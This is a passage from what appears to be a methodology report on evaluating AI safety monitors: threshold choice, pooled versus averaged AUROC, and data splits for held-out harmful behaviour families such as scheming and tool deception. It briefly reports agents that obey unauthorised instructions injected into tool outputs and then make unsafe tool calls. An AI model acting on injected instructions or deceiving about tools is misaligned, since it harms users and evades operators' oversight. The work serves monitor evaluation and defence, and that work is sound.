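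Test-set sizes usually reflect how easily researchers could collect examples, so they make poor weights for an operator. Someone who expects 30% of harmful cases to come from the bad domain should use that share instead, which gives 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%. This calculation requires the result for each domain, which nobody can recover from a published average.

### Comparisons within and between domains

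For AUROC, the pooled metric differs from both averages even when all domains are the same size. Pooled AUROC compares every harmful case with every benign case, including benign cases from other domains, whereas the averages use only pairs from the same domain. Let u_g be the share of all harmful cases that belong to domain g, and v_h the share of all benign cases that belong to domain h. Let A_gh be the chance that a random harmful case from g outscores a random benign case from h, with ties counting half. Then

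pooled AUROC = Σ u_g × v_h × A_gh, summed over all pairs of domains g and h.

The terms with g = h are the within-domain AUROCs. Movahhedrad and colleagues build on this decomposition and credit it to Kallus and Zhou's earlier work on the fairness of risk scores. If eight domains have the same size and base rate, only one eighth of the pairs in the pooled AUROC are within-domain. The other seven eighths are cross-domain comparisons, which a macro-average leaves out.

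A monitor can have a perfect AUROC within every domain and still have a poor AUROC when the domains are pooled. This happens in an example from Movahhedrad and colleagues, where the monitor's score depends mostly on the domain. The table shows the example for four domains of equal size, with half of the cases harmful.

| Domain | Score of every benign case | Score of every harmful case |
|---|---|---|
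| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 |

Within each domain, every harmful case scores higher than every benign case, so the macro-averaged AUROC is 1.0. But a harmful case from domain 1 scores below every benign case from the other three domains. If we pair each domain's harmful cases with each domain's benign cases, the harmful cases score higher in all four pairings within a domain and in six of the twelve pairings across domains. The pooled AUROC is therefore 10/16 = 0.625, and with ten such domains it would be 0.55.

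The low pooled value correctly reflects the monitor's poor performance when an operator uses a single threshold. At a false-alarm budget of 1%, the threshold has to be 16, and the monitor catches only the harmful cases in domain 4, which are 25% of the total. With a separate threshold for each domain, it would catch every harmful case with no false alarms.

Pooling can also make a useless monitor look good. Suppose there are two domains of 1,000 cases each, with 900 harmful cases in the first and 100 in the second. A monitor that scores every case in the first domain 1 and every case in the second 0 cannot distinguish harmful from benign cases within either domain, so its macro AUROC is 0.5. The pooled data contain a million pairs of one harmful and one benign case. The harmful case scores higher in 810,000 of them, lower in 10,000, and the same in 180,000. Ties count as half, so the pooled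 AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

If live traffic had the same proportions as the test set, the domain would be good evidence of harm. But the proportions usually come from how researchers assembled the test set, for example by taking most harmful cases from one source and most benign cases from another. If both domains had the same base rate on live traffic, this monitor's pooled AUROC on that traffic would be 0.5. Pooled AUROC depends on differences in base rate between domains, even though AUROC does not depend on the overall base rate.

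The TPR at 1% FPR would reveal this particular monitor's failure. A tenth of all benign cases share the top score with the harmful ones, so the monitor catches no harmful cases at any threshold with an FPR below 10%.

### One threshold for all domains or one for each

A macro-average of the TPR at a fixed FPR usually assumes a separate threshold in each slice. If τ_d is the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR on the benign cases of slice d within the budget, and there are K slices,

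macro-averaged TPR = (1/K) × Σ TPR_d(τ_d).

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, use this metric for a detector that sorts text into four classes: human writing, human writing polished by a language model, machine-written text, and machine-written text edited to seem human. They average over these classes rather than over domains. For each class, they treat its texts as positives and all other texts as negatives, and set a threshold at 1% FPR. They chose a macro-average so that the smallest class would count, since it has only 202 of the 3,200 test texts (about 6%) but gets a quarter of the weight.

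The detector DeTeCtive has a macro AUROC of 0.957 and an average TPR of 44.0% at 1% FPR. Its TPR is 98.6% and 77.2% on two classes and 0.0% on the other two. The two classes it misses are the largest, so an average weighted by class size would be only about 30%. At 5% FPR, the unweighted average rises to 92.8%, which is possible only if the TPR is at least 71% in every class. The detector can therefore recognise the two classes it misses at 1% FPR, but the threshold at that rate is too high to catch any of their texts.

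Researchers who study the detection of machine-written text often set a separate threshold for each domain, using human writing as the equivalent of benign traffic. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets a threshold for a 5% FPR in each domain of the RAID benchmark, then pools the decisions, so larger domains count for more. *RAID* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, recommends first calibrating detectors on human writing from the target domain, because neural detectors at common default thresholds flagged at least 1% of human texts and often over 10%.

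An operator can use separate thresholds only if the domain of each case is known when it arrives. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) points out that this is true for a web platform, because every post comes in through a particular forum, review page or comment box. A general chat assistant receives medical and programming questions through the same text box, so it would have to guess. Separate thresholds are even harder to use for behaviour families. Nobody knows in advance that a conversation belongs to the family "deception about tool calls", since knowing that would mean the deception had already been detected. Results for behaviour families should therefore use one shared threshold, as those of Feng and colleagues do.

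Separate thresholds can also leave too few benign cases in each slice. Cui and colleagues tested a method that sets a conformal threshold for each range of text lengths. When each range was 100 tokens wide, most ranges had too few human texts for a 0.1% FPR, so the detector never flagged anything in them. The method worked best with a single range for all lengths.

Researchers can unintentionally give each slice its own threshold. In its main comparison, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) uses the ROC curve of each test set to choose the threshold that gives a 5% FPR on that set, so every detector meets the budget by definition. The paper also tests the detectors with one threshold each, fixed on 2,000 human-written and 2,000 machine-written texts. With these fixed thresholds, the actual FPRs of the eight detectors ranged from 3.87% to 30.20% on one of the three benchmarks. An average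 of the TPRs from the main comparison would not show this difference.

### How a shared threshold distributes false alarms

If the monitor must use one threshold for all domains, its overall FPR can meet the budget while its FPR in some domains exceeds it. The two populations from the earlier score-shift example can serve as domains A and B, with equal traffic. Benign scores average one standard deviation higher in domain B, and the AUROC within each domain is 0.95. The table compares separate thresholds with a shared one at an overall FPR of 1%, with equal numbers of harmful cases in the two domains.

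| | Domain A | Domain B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds (2.326 and 3.326) | FPR 1%, TPR 50% | FPR 1%, TPR 50% | FPR 1%, TPR 50% |
| Shared threshold (3.076) | FPR 0.1%, TPR 23% | FPR 1.9%, TPR 60% | FPR 1%, TPR 41% |

With the shared threshold, about 95% of the false alarms come from domain B, while the monitor misses more than three quarters of the harmful cases in domain A. The pooled AUROC is 0.93, only slightly below the macro-average of 0.95, so neither shows how much detection differs between the domains. With a separate threshold for each domain, the macro-averaged TPR would be 50%, which an operator with one threshold could not achieve.

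Cui and colleagues measured this unevenness for 18 detectors of machine-written text. They set one threshold for each detector, chosen to give a 0.1% FPR on 3,000 human texts drawn equally from eight kinds of writing. They then counted false alarms on 7,521 other human texts. The table shows the results for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, with a 95% upper confidence bound on the true FPR.

| Section | Human texts | False alarms | Upper bound on FPR |
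|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 1,000 | 8 | 1.44% |
| Reddit posts | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% |
| Books | 1,000 | 3 | 0.77% |
| Abstracts | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% |
| News | 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| Reviews | 521 | 0 | 0.57% |
| All | 7,521 | 21 | 0.40% |

Overall, the detector flagged 0.28% of human texts, nearly three times the target. Poetry makes up 13% of the texts but accounts for 38% of the false alarms. Its measured FPR is 0.8%, eight times the target, so the pooled figure understates how often the detector wrongly flags poems.

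### Winning in every domain but losing overall

Developers often use averages to choose between monitors, and a natural safeguard is to check that the monitor with the better average also does better in every domain. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that this check is not enough if the final measure is pooled AUROC. They compare the score that is perfect within each group but ranks cases mostly by group with one that ignores groups. The second score is 0 for every benign case. For each harmful case, it is 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, so its AUROC is 0.71 in any mix of groups.

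| Mix | Perfect within each group | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two equal groups | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three equal groups | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The score that is perfect within groups does better in each group and in every mix of two groups, but worse when all three are equally common. Movahhedrad and colleagues show that similar examples exist for any number of groups, so even checking every smaller combination can miss a reversal.

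To see whether reversals happen in practice, the researchers reanalysed published results for 35 uncertainty scores, which are meant to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. The data contain 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: multiple-choice questions, questions about a story, school mathematics and trivia. The researchers compared all 595 pairs of scores on half of the data, then checked their findings on the other half. In this second half, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, the losing score came out ahead on some mix of the tasks.

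In one such pair, a score based on the probability of the model's whole answer had a higher AUROC than another score, NLI degree, by at least 0.014 on every task and by 0.080 with all four tasks weighted equally. On a mix of half mathematics and half trivia, its AUROC was 0.079 lower. A likely reason is that a long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, so a correct solution to a mathematics problem can look less certain than a wrong answer to a trivia question. Moving about 17% of the equal mix from some tasks to others was enough to put the score 0.01 behind NLI degree.

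The 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues aligned the scores across tasks. They replaced each score with its approximate rank among the same method's scores on the same task, using the first half of the data to work out the ranks. This requires no labels and leaves the order within each task unchanged. If alignment is exact, the difference in pooled AUROC between two methods is

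overall gap = Σ q_g × π_g × (1 − π_g) × gap_g / (p × (1 − p)),

where q_g is the share of cases in group g, π_g the share of those that are positive, p the overall share of positives, and gap_g the difference in AUROC within the group. None of the weights is negative, so a method that wins in every group must also win overall. Alignment cannot settle cases where different methods win on different tasks, and the order still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, compared with 422 before.

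However, aligning scores across domains removes real differences in risk between them. In the earlier example, 90% of cases are harmful in one domain and 10% in the other. A monitor that scores every harmful case above every benign one has a pooled AUROC of 1.0. Converting its scores to percentile ranks within each domain gives the same score to the cases at the 50th percentile of each, although the case in the first domain is harmful and the one in the second is benign. The pooled AUROC falls to 0.68.

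Movahhedrad and colleagues also tried ranking each score only against the negative cases in its task, here the correct answers. With this method, one of the 239 winners had a reversal. A safety monitor's scores would be ranked against benign cases, so that a shared threshold on the ranks gives every domain the same FPR. The perfect monitor would keep its AUROC of 1.0. The method needs labelled benign cases from every domain, but where harm is rare, nearly all traffic is benign, so ranking against all traffic gives almost the same ranks.

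The study tested no safety monitors, so how often they would show such reversals is unknown. Many of the reversals it found also depend on the definition of a correct answer. In the first half of the data, 62 pairs had one member that won on every task but lost on some mix of tasks. Only 13 of these reversals persisted in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. Every reversal in the data also appeared in a mix of just two tasks, so checking the tasks two at a time would have found them all.

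Results on other data were mixed. In 15 of 18 comparisons between detectors of image-classification errors, the same detector won in all four families of image corruption and stayed ahead under every mix of the families. In a small test with a second language model, one of four winners lost under a mix of tasks. Aligning by rank reduced its deficit from 0.037 to 0.026, and the interval for the remaining deficit includes zero.

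### The case for averages

Averages are much less noisy than results for single slices. If a monitor's true TPR is 80% in each of ten slices, with 50 harmful cases per slice, the standard error of the measured TPR is 5.7 percentage points for one slice and 1.8 for the macro-average. An average also gives a single ranking of monitors. Rankings often differ between slices, and a developer who has to release one monitor needs some way to choose.

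In leave-one-domain-out tests, Li and colleagues trained their detector and two rivals on three domains and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each domain. Their detector's TPR at 1% FPR averages 52.8% over the four tests, compared with 43.4% and 38.7% for the rivals, so it is the best choice of the three when the domain is unknown. But its TPR ranges from 76.3% on research papers to 30.8% in the domain called Writing, where all three detectors are within one percentage point of each other. The higher average therefore doesn't help an operator who handles mainly that kind of text.

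Reporting only the worst slice would draw attention to such failures, but the lowest of several noisy results is too low on average. In the example with ten equal slices, the worst measured TPR would average about 71%, although the true TPR is 80% in every slice. With only ten harmful cases per slice, it would average about 59%. Dividing the same data more finely therefore makes a monitor look worse, which gives developers a reason to publish fewer slices.

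A monitor can also fail unfairly when one section of the test data is small. Cui and colleagues require the upper bound on the FPR to be at most 1% in every section. A detector called RADAR raised two false alarms on 7,521 texts, the fewest of any detector, but both were among the 521 reviews. Its bound for reviews is 1.20%, so it fails. With 1,000 reviews and the same alarm rate, RADAR would have raised about four false alarms and passed with a bound of 0.91%.

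The more slices there are, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. If Fast-DetectGPT's 21 false alarms had fallen at random among the texts, about three would have been in poetry. The chance of eight or more in poetry would be about 0.4%, but the chance of eight or more in at least one of the eight sections would be about 3%. The excess in poetry is probably real, but the evidence would be stronger if Cui and colleagues had suspected poetry beforehand.

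Confidence intervals can be widened to account for the number of slices. To have 95% confidence that eight upper bounds all hold, each bound needs a confidence of about 99.4%. Cui and colleagues' detector raised four false alarms on Reddit posts, and this correction would raise its upper bound there from 0.91% to about 1.2%, which is above their limit. More data would narrow the intervals, but the amount needed can be large. Movahhedrad and colleagues simulated the three-group example using intervals that hold for every mix of the groups at once. They could confirm the reversal in 32 of 500 simulations with 8,000 cases per group, and in all 500 with 32,000 cases per group.

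These objections apply to publishing the worst slice alone, not to a table that gives the result for every slice, with its number of cases and an interval, next to the average. For the monitor with nine good domains and one bad one, the table would look like this, assuming 200 harmful cases in each good domain and 20 in the bad one.

| Slice | Caught | TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains 1 to 9, each | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% |
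| Domain 10 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Macro-average | – | 86% | about 85% to 87% |
| Pooled | 1,711 of 1,820 | 94% | 93% to 95% |

The intervals for the two averages are narrow because they reflect only sampling error, not differences between domains. Domain 10 has so few cases that its TPR is uncertain, but even the top of its interval is far below the TPRs in the other domains.

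## Dividing behaviour families between training, calibration and testing

Separate results for each slice show how a monitor performs on new kinds of harm only if its developers kept those slices out of development. Many developers instead split their data at random, for example into 70% of cases for training and 30% for testing.

### Why random splits overstate generalisation

Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios in which an assistant helps with fraud, and has a language model produce ten versions of each. After a random 70/30 split between training and testing, virtually every test case has another version of the same scenario in the training data, because the chance that all nine other versions land in the test set is about 0.3⁹, or 0.002%. The test therefore mostly measures whether the monitor recognises scenarios it has already seen.

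Cases can also share a template or a generating model. If one language model wrote all the harmful cases and another wrote all the benign ones, a monitor could succeed by recognising the first model's style. A random split would not expose this, because that style would appear on both sides. The collection in *When Benchmarks Lie* has a similar weakness, since six of its 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so knowing the dataset often reveals the label. A simple classifier identified the dataset from a model's activations with 89% accuracy. Across four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on unseen datasets than in ordinary cross-validation. Dataset recognition may not explain the whole gap, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed AUROC.

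In network security, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a detector caught 79.7% of attacks when each recording session stayed in one partition, and 93.7% when a random split spread sessions across both. The macro-averaged F1 score was about 88% either way because the random split also produced more false alarms, so a developer who checked only F1 would not have noticed the leak. Similarly, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects earlier results that were too high because a random split had put rows from the same question in different partitions.

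Overlap does not always raise the score. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but excluding them left overall AUROC at about 0.96. In the foundational rights domain, however, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of that domain's 200 cases remained, so a 95% interval for the lower figure runs from about 0.55 to 0.91, and much of the fall could be due to chance. Heavy overlap leaves few clean cases for measuring its effect, so it is better to prevent overlap when dividing the data.

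### Splitting by shared origin and by family

Splitting by origin keeps cases with a common source together. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) gives each case i a group label g(i) before the split and applies the rule

if g(i) = g(j), then partition(i) = partition(j).

A group could be a scenario, a prompt or a user task. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends grouping by the highest practical unit that keeps related cases from crossing between splits, such as a customer instead of a single bank statement. If cases A and B share a scenario, and B and C share a template, all three belong in one group. If every case has the same template, this rule puts them all in one group, and the developer needs more templates before splitting the data.

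One easy way to apply the rule is to assign partitions by prompt. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) removes differences in capitals and spacing, converts each prompt to a number with a hash function, and uses the number to assign the prompt to training, validation or test. All responses to a prompt are therefore in the same partition. Reworded versions of a prompt can still be split across partitions, so developers need scenario labels to keep them together.

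For live traffic, the test data should also be more recent than the training data. According to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random split mixes future behaviour, which no deployed detector could have seen, into the training data.

Splitting by origin gives a fair test on new examples of known harms. To test a monitor on new kinds of harm, a developer has to keep whole behaviour families out of training. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, uses "family" in a narrower sense. Each of its "trap families" is a set of variants with the same core, which this report would call an origin group, and all of the families test for sycophancy. The paper uses 18 families per subject for development and 42 for testing, so its split measures performance on new scenarios.

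A test can vary origin and family separately. *The Model's Tell* (2026), on detecting attempts to extract confidential text, has one test set with new content, one with new attack templates, one with both and one with neither. Comparing results on the four shows which change lowers detection. A developer with a held-out behaviour family can similarly generate half of the family's cases with a language model that wrote training data and half with one that did not.

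### One job for each partition

Each partition should inform only the decisions listed for it.

| Partition | Contents | Decisions it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Familiar harmful families and benign cases | The monitor's weights |
| Development | New scenarios from the familiar families, a few other families, benign cases | Layer, prompt, weights for combining scores, alarm rule |
| Calibration | Benign traffic | The threshold |
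| In-distribution test | New scenarios from the familiar families, new benign traffic | None |
| Held-out test | Families and benign populations absent from every other partition | None |

The calibration set needs only benign cases, because the false-positive rate depends only on their scores. This makes calibration possible before launch, when an operator can sample benign traffic but not harms that have yet to occur. The operator can expect later benign traffic to resemble the sample, at least for a while.

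A threshold based on harmful cases would depend heavily on which families the developer had. Suppose benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer wants to catch 90% of one known family. If that family's scores average 3.5 with the same spread, the threshold is 2.2 and the FPR is 1.3%. If they average 2, the threshold is 0.7 and the FPR is 24%. Neither threshold guarantees any particular detection rate on a new family, whose scores may be lower still.

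During development, harmful families left out of the training data can show which layer or alarm rule works on harms absent from that data, provided that the developer compares the designs at the same FPR. This requires a temporary threshold set on benign development data. After choosing a design and training the final version, the developer sets the real threshold on the calibration set.

### When a held-out family becomes development data

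A developer who tries 20 layers on a held-out family and keeps the best one has used that family for development. Suppose all 20 layers have a true TPR of 40% and the family has 100 cases. If errors were independent across layers, the best measured TPR would average about 49%. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real overestimate would be smaller. With 1,000 cases, the overestimate would be at most about three points.

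A layer may also suit this family and no other, and more data doesn't fix that. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, accuracy on one email dataset ranged from 24% to 84% across seven choices of layer and token position, while another dataset was hardest at a setting where the email dataset did well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the study used the final layer by default, even though another layer did slightly better. For the other models, it chose the layer and position by accuracy on the held-out datasets, so their reported AUROCs are probably a little too high.

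In research on models meant for unfamiliar data, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls selecting a model on the test domain "oracle" selection. It distinguishes this from selecting on data like the training data or by leaving out one training domain at a time. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that most of the reported gains on one image test vanished when researchers stopped using the test environment to select models. It tries a separate environment just for selection, which is the role of the development families here. Oracle results can still be informative if clearly labelled, and *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, includes them alongside its main results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because a choice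 that suits one by luck is less likely to suit them all.

Selection after the fact can add a lot to AUROC in deception detection too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single probe for all types of deception, and by 0.108 when they matched probes to types after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type in advance could achieve similar gains, but the developer wouldn't know the type of a new harm.

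Information about a held-out family can also reach a monitor indirectly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains on one family of deception and tests on three others, using the layer with the highest cross-domain AUROC in an earlier study. If that study included the same three families, they influenced the choice of layer. A developer might also read the held-out cases the monitor missed and write similar training examples. Even a short description of the test set can convey useful information. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained useful probes on examples generated from one-sentence descriptions of its test sets.

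A held-out family needs replacing as soon as its results have influenced any decision about the monitor. Developers can still use it for development or training. Publishing results also makes a family less useful for testing, though more slowly, because other developers copy the designs that did well. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists this kind of overfitting through repeated use among the common concerns about test sets. A log of every run on the held-out families, with the date and any change that followed, would let readers judge how much earlier use has weakened the test.

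### Judging whether a family is new

A behaviour family with a new name may already be in the training data. One can check by searching the training data for the behaviour, as Feng and colleagues did with a language model as judge, or by measuring how similar each test case is to the training data. *Refnd* (2026) takes the second approach for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. It finds the training peptide most similar to each test peptide and treats a similarity above 50% as a sign that the two belong to the same family. After a random split, many test peptides had near-copies in the training data.

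Developers of monitors could compare conversations in the same way using text embeddings, which represent meaning as vectors. No similarity threshold would suit every kind of text, so reporting the TPR separately for the closest and most distant cases would be more informative. If the monitor catches only the close ones, the family's average TPR is a poor guide to how well it detects more distant harms.

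Detection results can also show that two apparently separate datasets belong in the same family. *When Benchmarks Lie* first left one dataset at a time out of training, then whole categories. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful help. The probe classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly when only one of the two was left out, but 44.6% when both were, so the first figure depended heavily on having a related dataset in training. For jailbreaks and for attacks hidden in documents, the two figures differed by about one percentage point.

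How closely test families can resemble training families depends on the aim of the test. If an operator mainly expects variations on known harms, a test family related to the training families is realistic. To support a claim about unforeseen harms, the developer should keep related families on the same side of the split. In the MOOD results, training on hidden tool calls raised detection of lies about missing tools, so those two families belong together.

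### Fixed sets, leave-one-out tests and later collection

The simplest design permanently reserves a few families for testing. Developers train the monitor once, test the version they will deploy, and can compare it with later versions. But the result covers only those families, and they become less new each time developers test a version on them.

A leave-one-out design trains a separate monitor for each family, using all the others, and tests it on the family left out, so every family gets a result. These results describe the training method rather than the deployed monitor, which would normally be trained on all the families. The repeated training takes modest compute for small probes but a lot for guard models. Developers who use the average result to choose between designs also need other families for the final test.

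In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) used leave-one-out with seven safety benchmarks and nine language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe reads every layer's activations at the end of a prompt. For each layer, it measures the prompt's distance from the average safe and average unsafe prompt, its distance from the nearest training examples, and its position relative to a trained linear boundary. It condenses these measurements into 39 numbers and combines them into one score.

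Sim and Park compared it with a probe on the best single layer and with a simpler multi-layer probe that uses only the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations. They chose the single layer using only the six training benchmarks, so the held-out benchmark did not influence the choice. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the nine models. In the ordinary test, the training and test data both included all seven benchmarks, with paired prompts kept together.

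| Test | Best single layer | Class averages | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.941 | 0.911 | 0.955 |
| BeaverTails left out | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat left out | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF left out | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.903 |
| JBB-Behaviors left out | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.862 |
| XSTest left out | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak left out | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
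| DoNotAnswer left out | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.974 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

Class averages rank last on the ordinary test, but when a benchmark is left out, they beat the single layer in 46 of 63 combinations of model and benchmark. A trained boundary separates familiar prompts more sharply, but on a new benchmark it kept an average of only 43% of that separation, while the class averages lost none on average.

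Geometry-Lite looks weaker at low false-positive rates. On three benchmarks that Sim and Park had labelled hard before comparing methods, it caught 29.1% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate when the benchmark was left out of training. A version that used only distances from the class averages caught 37.5%. A developer might now prefer that version, but would need new benchmarks to test the choice, because the left-out ones were used to make it.

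Leaving out a benchmark is also a weaker test than leaving out a behaviour family. The benchmarks all concern harmful prompts. Two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, come from overlapping research teams, so a monitor tested on one may have learned from similar material in the other.

The third design uses new families collected after the developer has frozen the monitor, so their contents can't have shaped it, even by accident. This is the best evidence about new harms, but it arrives late and may be scarce. The browser-agent test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* showed that fixing the protocol in advance does not guarantee enough cases. If a developer finds new cases through the monitor's own alarms, the harms it missed will be absent and the TPR will look too high.

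The three designs work well together. A developer can use leave-one-out on the training and development families to choose the monitor's design, test the frozen monitor once on a fixed held-out set, and add newly collected families as they appear.

### Why benign cases must resemble the harmful ones

Keeping families apart does not help if the benign cases are too easy. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied monitors for agents that may read an unauthorised instruction in a tool's output. It calls an agent "exposed" if it has encountered such an attack and "committed" if it then makes an unsafe tool call. Many exposed agents ignore the instruction, so a useful monitor would predict commitment rather than exposure.

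The main test used office tasks and an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. It had 40 runs without an attack, 99 in which the agent encountered an attack but acted safely, and 141 in which it encountered an attack and acted unsafely. Sinha trained a simple activation probe to separate the unsafe runs from all the others. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for distinguishing safe runs with an attack from runs without one, but only 0.629 for distinguishing unsafe from safe runs when both involved an attack. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm before the action in all 141 unsafe runs and all 99 safe runs with an attack.

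Over all 280 runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.736. This is the average of 0.629 and about 1.0, weighted by the 99 exposed and 40 clean runs that the agent completed safely. With 1,000 clean runs of the same kind instead of 40, the AUROC would be about 0.97, although the probe would be no better at predicting unsafe actions.

Sinha then trained probes only on exposed runs, so exposure could no longer help separate the classes. The table gives AUROCs for predictions made before the action. The last column gives results when all runs of a user task are in the same partition.

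| Agent's model | Exposure, mixed training | Unsafe action, mixed training | Unsafe action, exposed runs only | Same, grouped by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

The training contrast explains only part of the improvement on Qwen, because the later probes also used a stronger classifier. With the original classifier, AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.763. On Mistral, the mixed training data produced a probe that predicted unsafe actions fairly well but scored exposed runs below clean ones. A monitor trained on mixed data can therefore learn to detect different things on different models, and separate tests are needed to find out which.

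Grouping by task also lowered the score of a text classifier based on word frequencies. It matched the Qwen probe at first, with an AUROC of 0.855, but fell to 0.780 with grouped tasks, compared with 0.795 for the probe. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the study gives no firm evidence that activations predict commitment better than text does.

The logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.572 on four other attack templates, while the simpler classifier's was 0.756. Sinha made the simpler one the primary monitor because it was more stable across such changes, and acknowledges making this choice after seeing the results. By the rule above, those templates are now development data. All the results come from one benchmark and models of about 7 billion parameters. To catch 90% of unsafe actions on Qwen, the logistic probe would also flag 34% of safe exposed runs, which is far too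 many for an automatic stop.

Every harmful family should therefore have benign counterparts that share its topic, format, length and generating model and differ only in the harmful behaviour. For lies about tools, the counterpart is an honest report that a tool has failed. Tests of deception also need truthful answers given under an instruction to deceive, because *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* shows that some probes detect the instruction. Counterparts belong in the training and test sets, but they should not replace ordinary traffic in the calibration set, because they are much rarer than ordinary traffic in actual use.

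### A worked design with eight families

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an assistant that writes code and uses tools, and it allows a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. It has examples from eight families of harmful behaviour and three sources of benign data: its live traffic, harmless counterparts for each family, and conversations in Swahili, which is absent from the training data.

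The three families with the most examples are used for training. Two others help the company choose a design, and three are held out for the final test. The company first considered lies about failed tools and secret tool use as separate families, but merged them into "tool deception" because they are related. Each case in the table comes from a different scenario, user or conversation, so the table counts independent samples.

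| Data | Training | Development | Calibration | In-distribution test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 1,400 | 300 | – | 300 | – |
| Harassment | 1,400 | 300 | – | 300 | – |
| Dangerous medical advice | 1,400 | 300 | – | 300 | – |
| Privacy breaches | – | 300 | – | – | – |
| Scheming | – | 300 | – | – | – |
| Tool deception | – | – | – | – | 300 |
| Insecure code | – | – | – | – | 300 |
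| Extreme sycophancy | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| Benign: live traffic | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | – |
| Benign: counterparts | 4,200 | 1,500 | – | 900 | 660 |
| Benign: Swahili | – | – | – | – | 500 |

Before training anything, the company checks whether the partitions are large enough. The 3,000 calibration cases are about ten times the minimum of 299 for a 1% false-positive budget at 95% confidence. By the binomial rule, 20 of them may score above the threshold, so the threshold will be the 21st-highest score. The TPR will be accurate to within about 6 percentage points for sets of 300 harmful cases and about 13 points for the 60 sycophancy cases. Sets of 300 counterparts are just large enough to show an FPR below 1% if none raises an alarm, but the 60 for sycophancy are too few. The company decides to keep the sycophancy slice and publish its wide intervals.

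It trains several candidate monitors and compares them on the development data, using temporary thresholds set on the 3,000 benign development cases. It then freezes the chosen monitor, sets its threshold on the calibration set and runs each test once. Each AUROC below compares a family with its own counterparts, and the FPR is measured on those counterparts. The ranges are 95% intervals.

Invented in-distribution results:

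| Slice | AUROC | TPR at the threshold for 1% FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 276/300, 92% (88–95%) | 9/300, 3.0% (1.4–5.6%) |
| Harassment | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | 285/300, 95% (92–97%) | 2/300, 0.7% (0.1–2.4%) |
| Dangerous medical advice | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 240/300, 80% (75–84%) | 6/300, 2.0% (0.7–4.3%) |
| Live traffic | – | – | 21/3,000, 0.7% (0.4–1.1%) |

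Invented out-of-distribution results:

| Slice | AUROC | TPR at the threshold for 1% FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool deception | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 39/300, 13% (9–17%) | 3/300, 1.0% (0.2–2.9%) |
| Insecure code | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 3/300, 1% (0.2–2.9%) | 0/300, 0% (0–1.2%) |
| Extreme sycophancy | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 33/60, 55% (42–68%) | 1/60, 1.7% (0.04–8.9%) |
| Swahili | – | – | 40/500, 8.0% (5.8–10.7%) |

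The mean true-positive rate is 89% for the familiar families and 23% for the held-out ones. The threshold keeps false alarms within budget on live traffic overall, but harmless questions about fraud raise about three times as many as the budget allows, and Swahili conversations raise about eight times as many.

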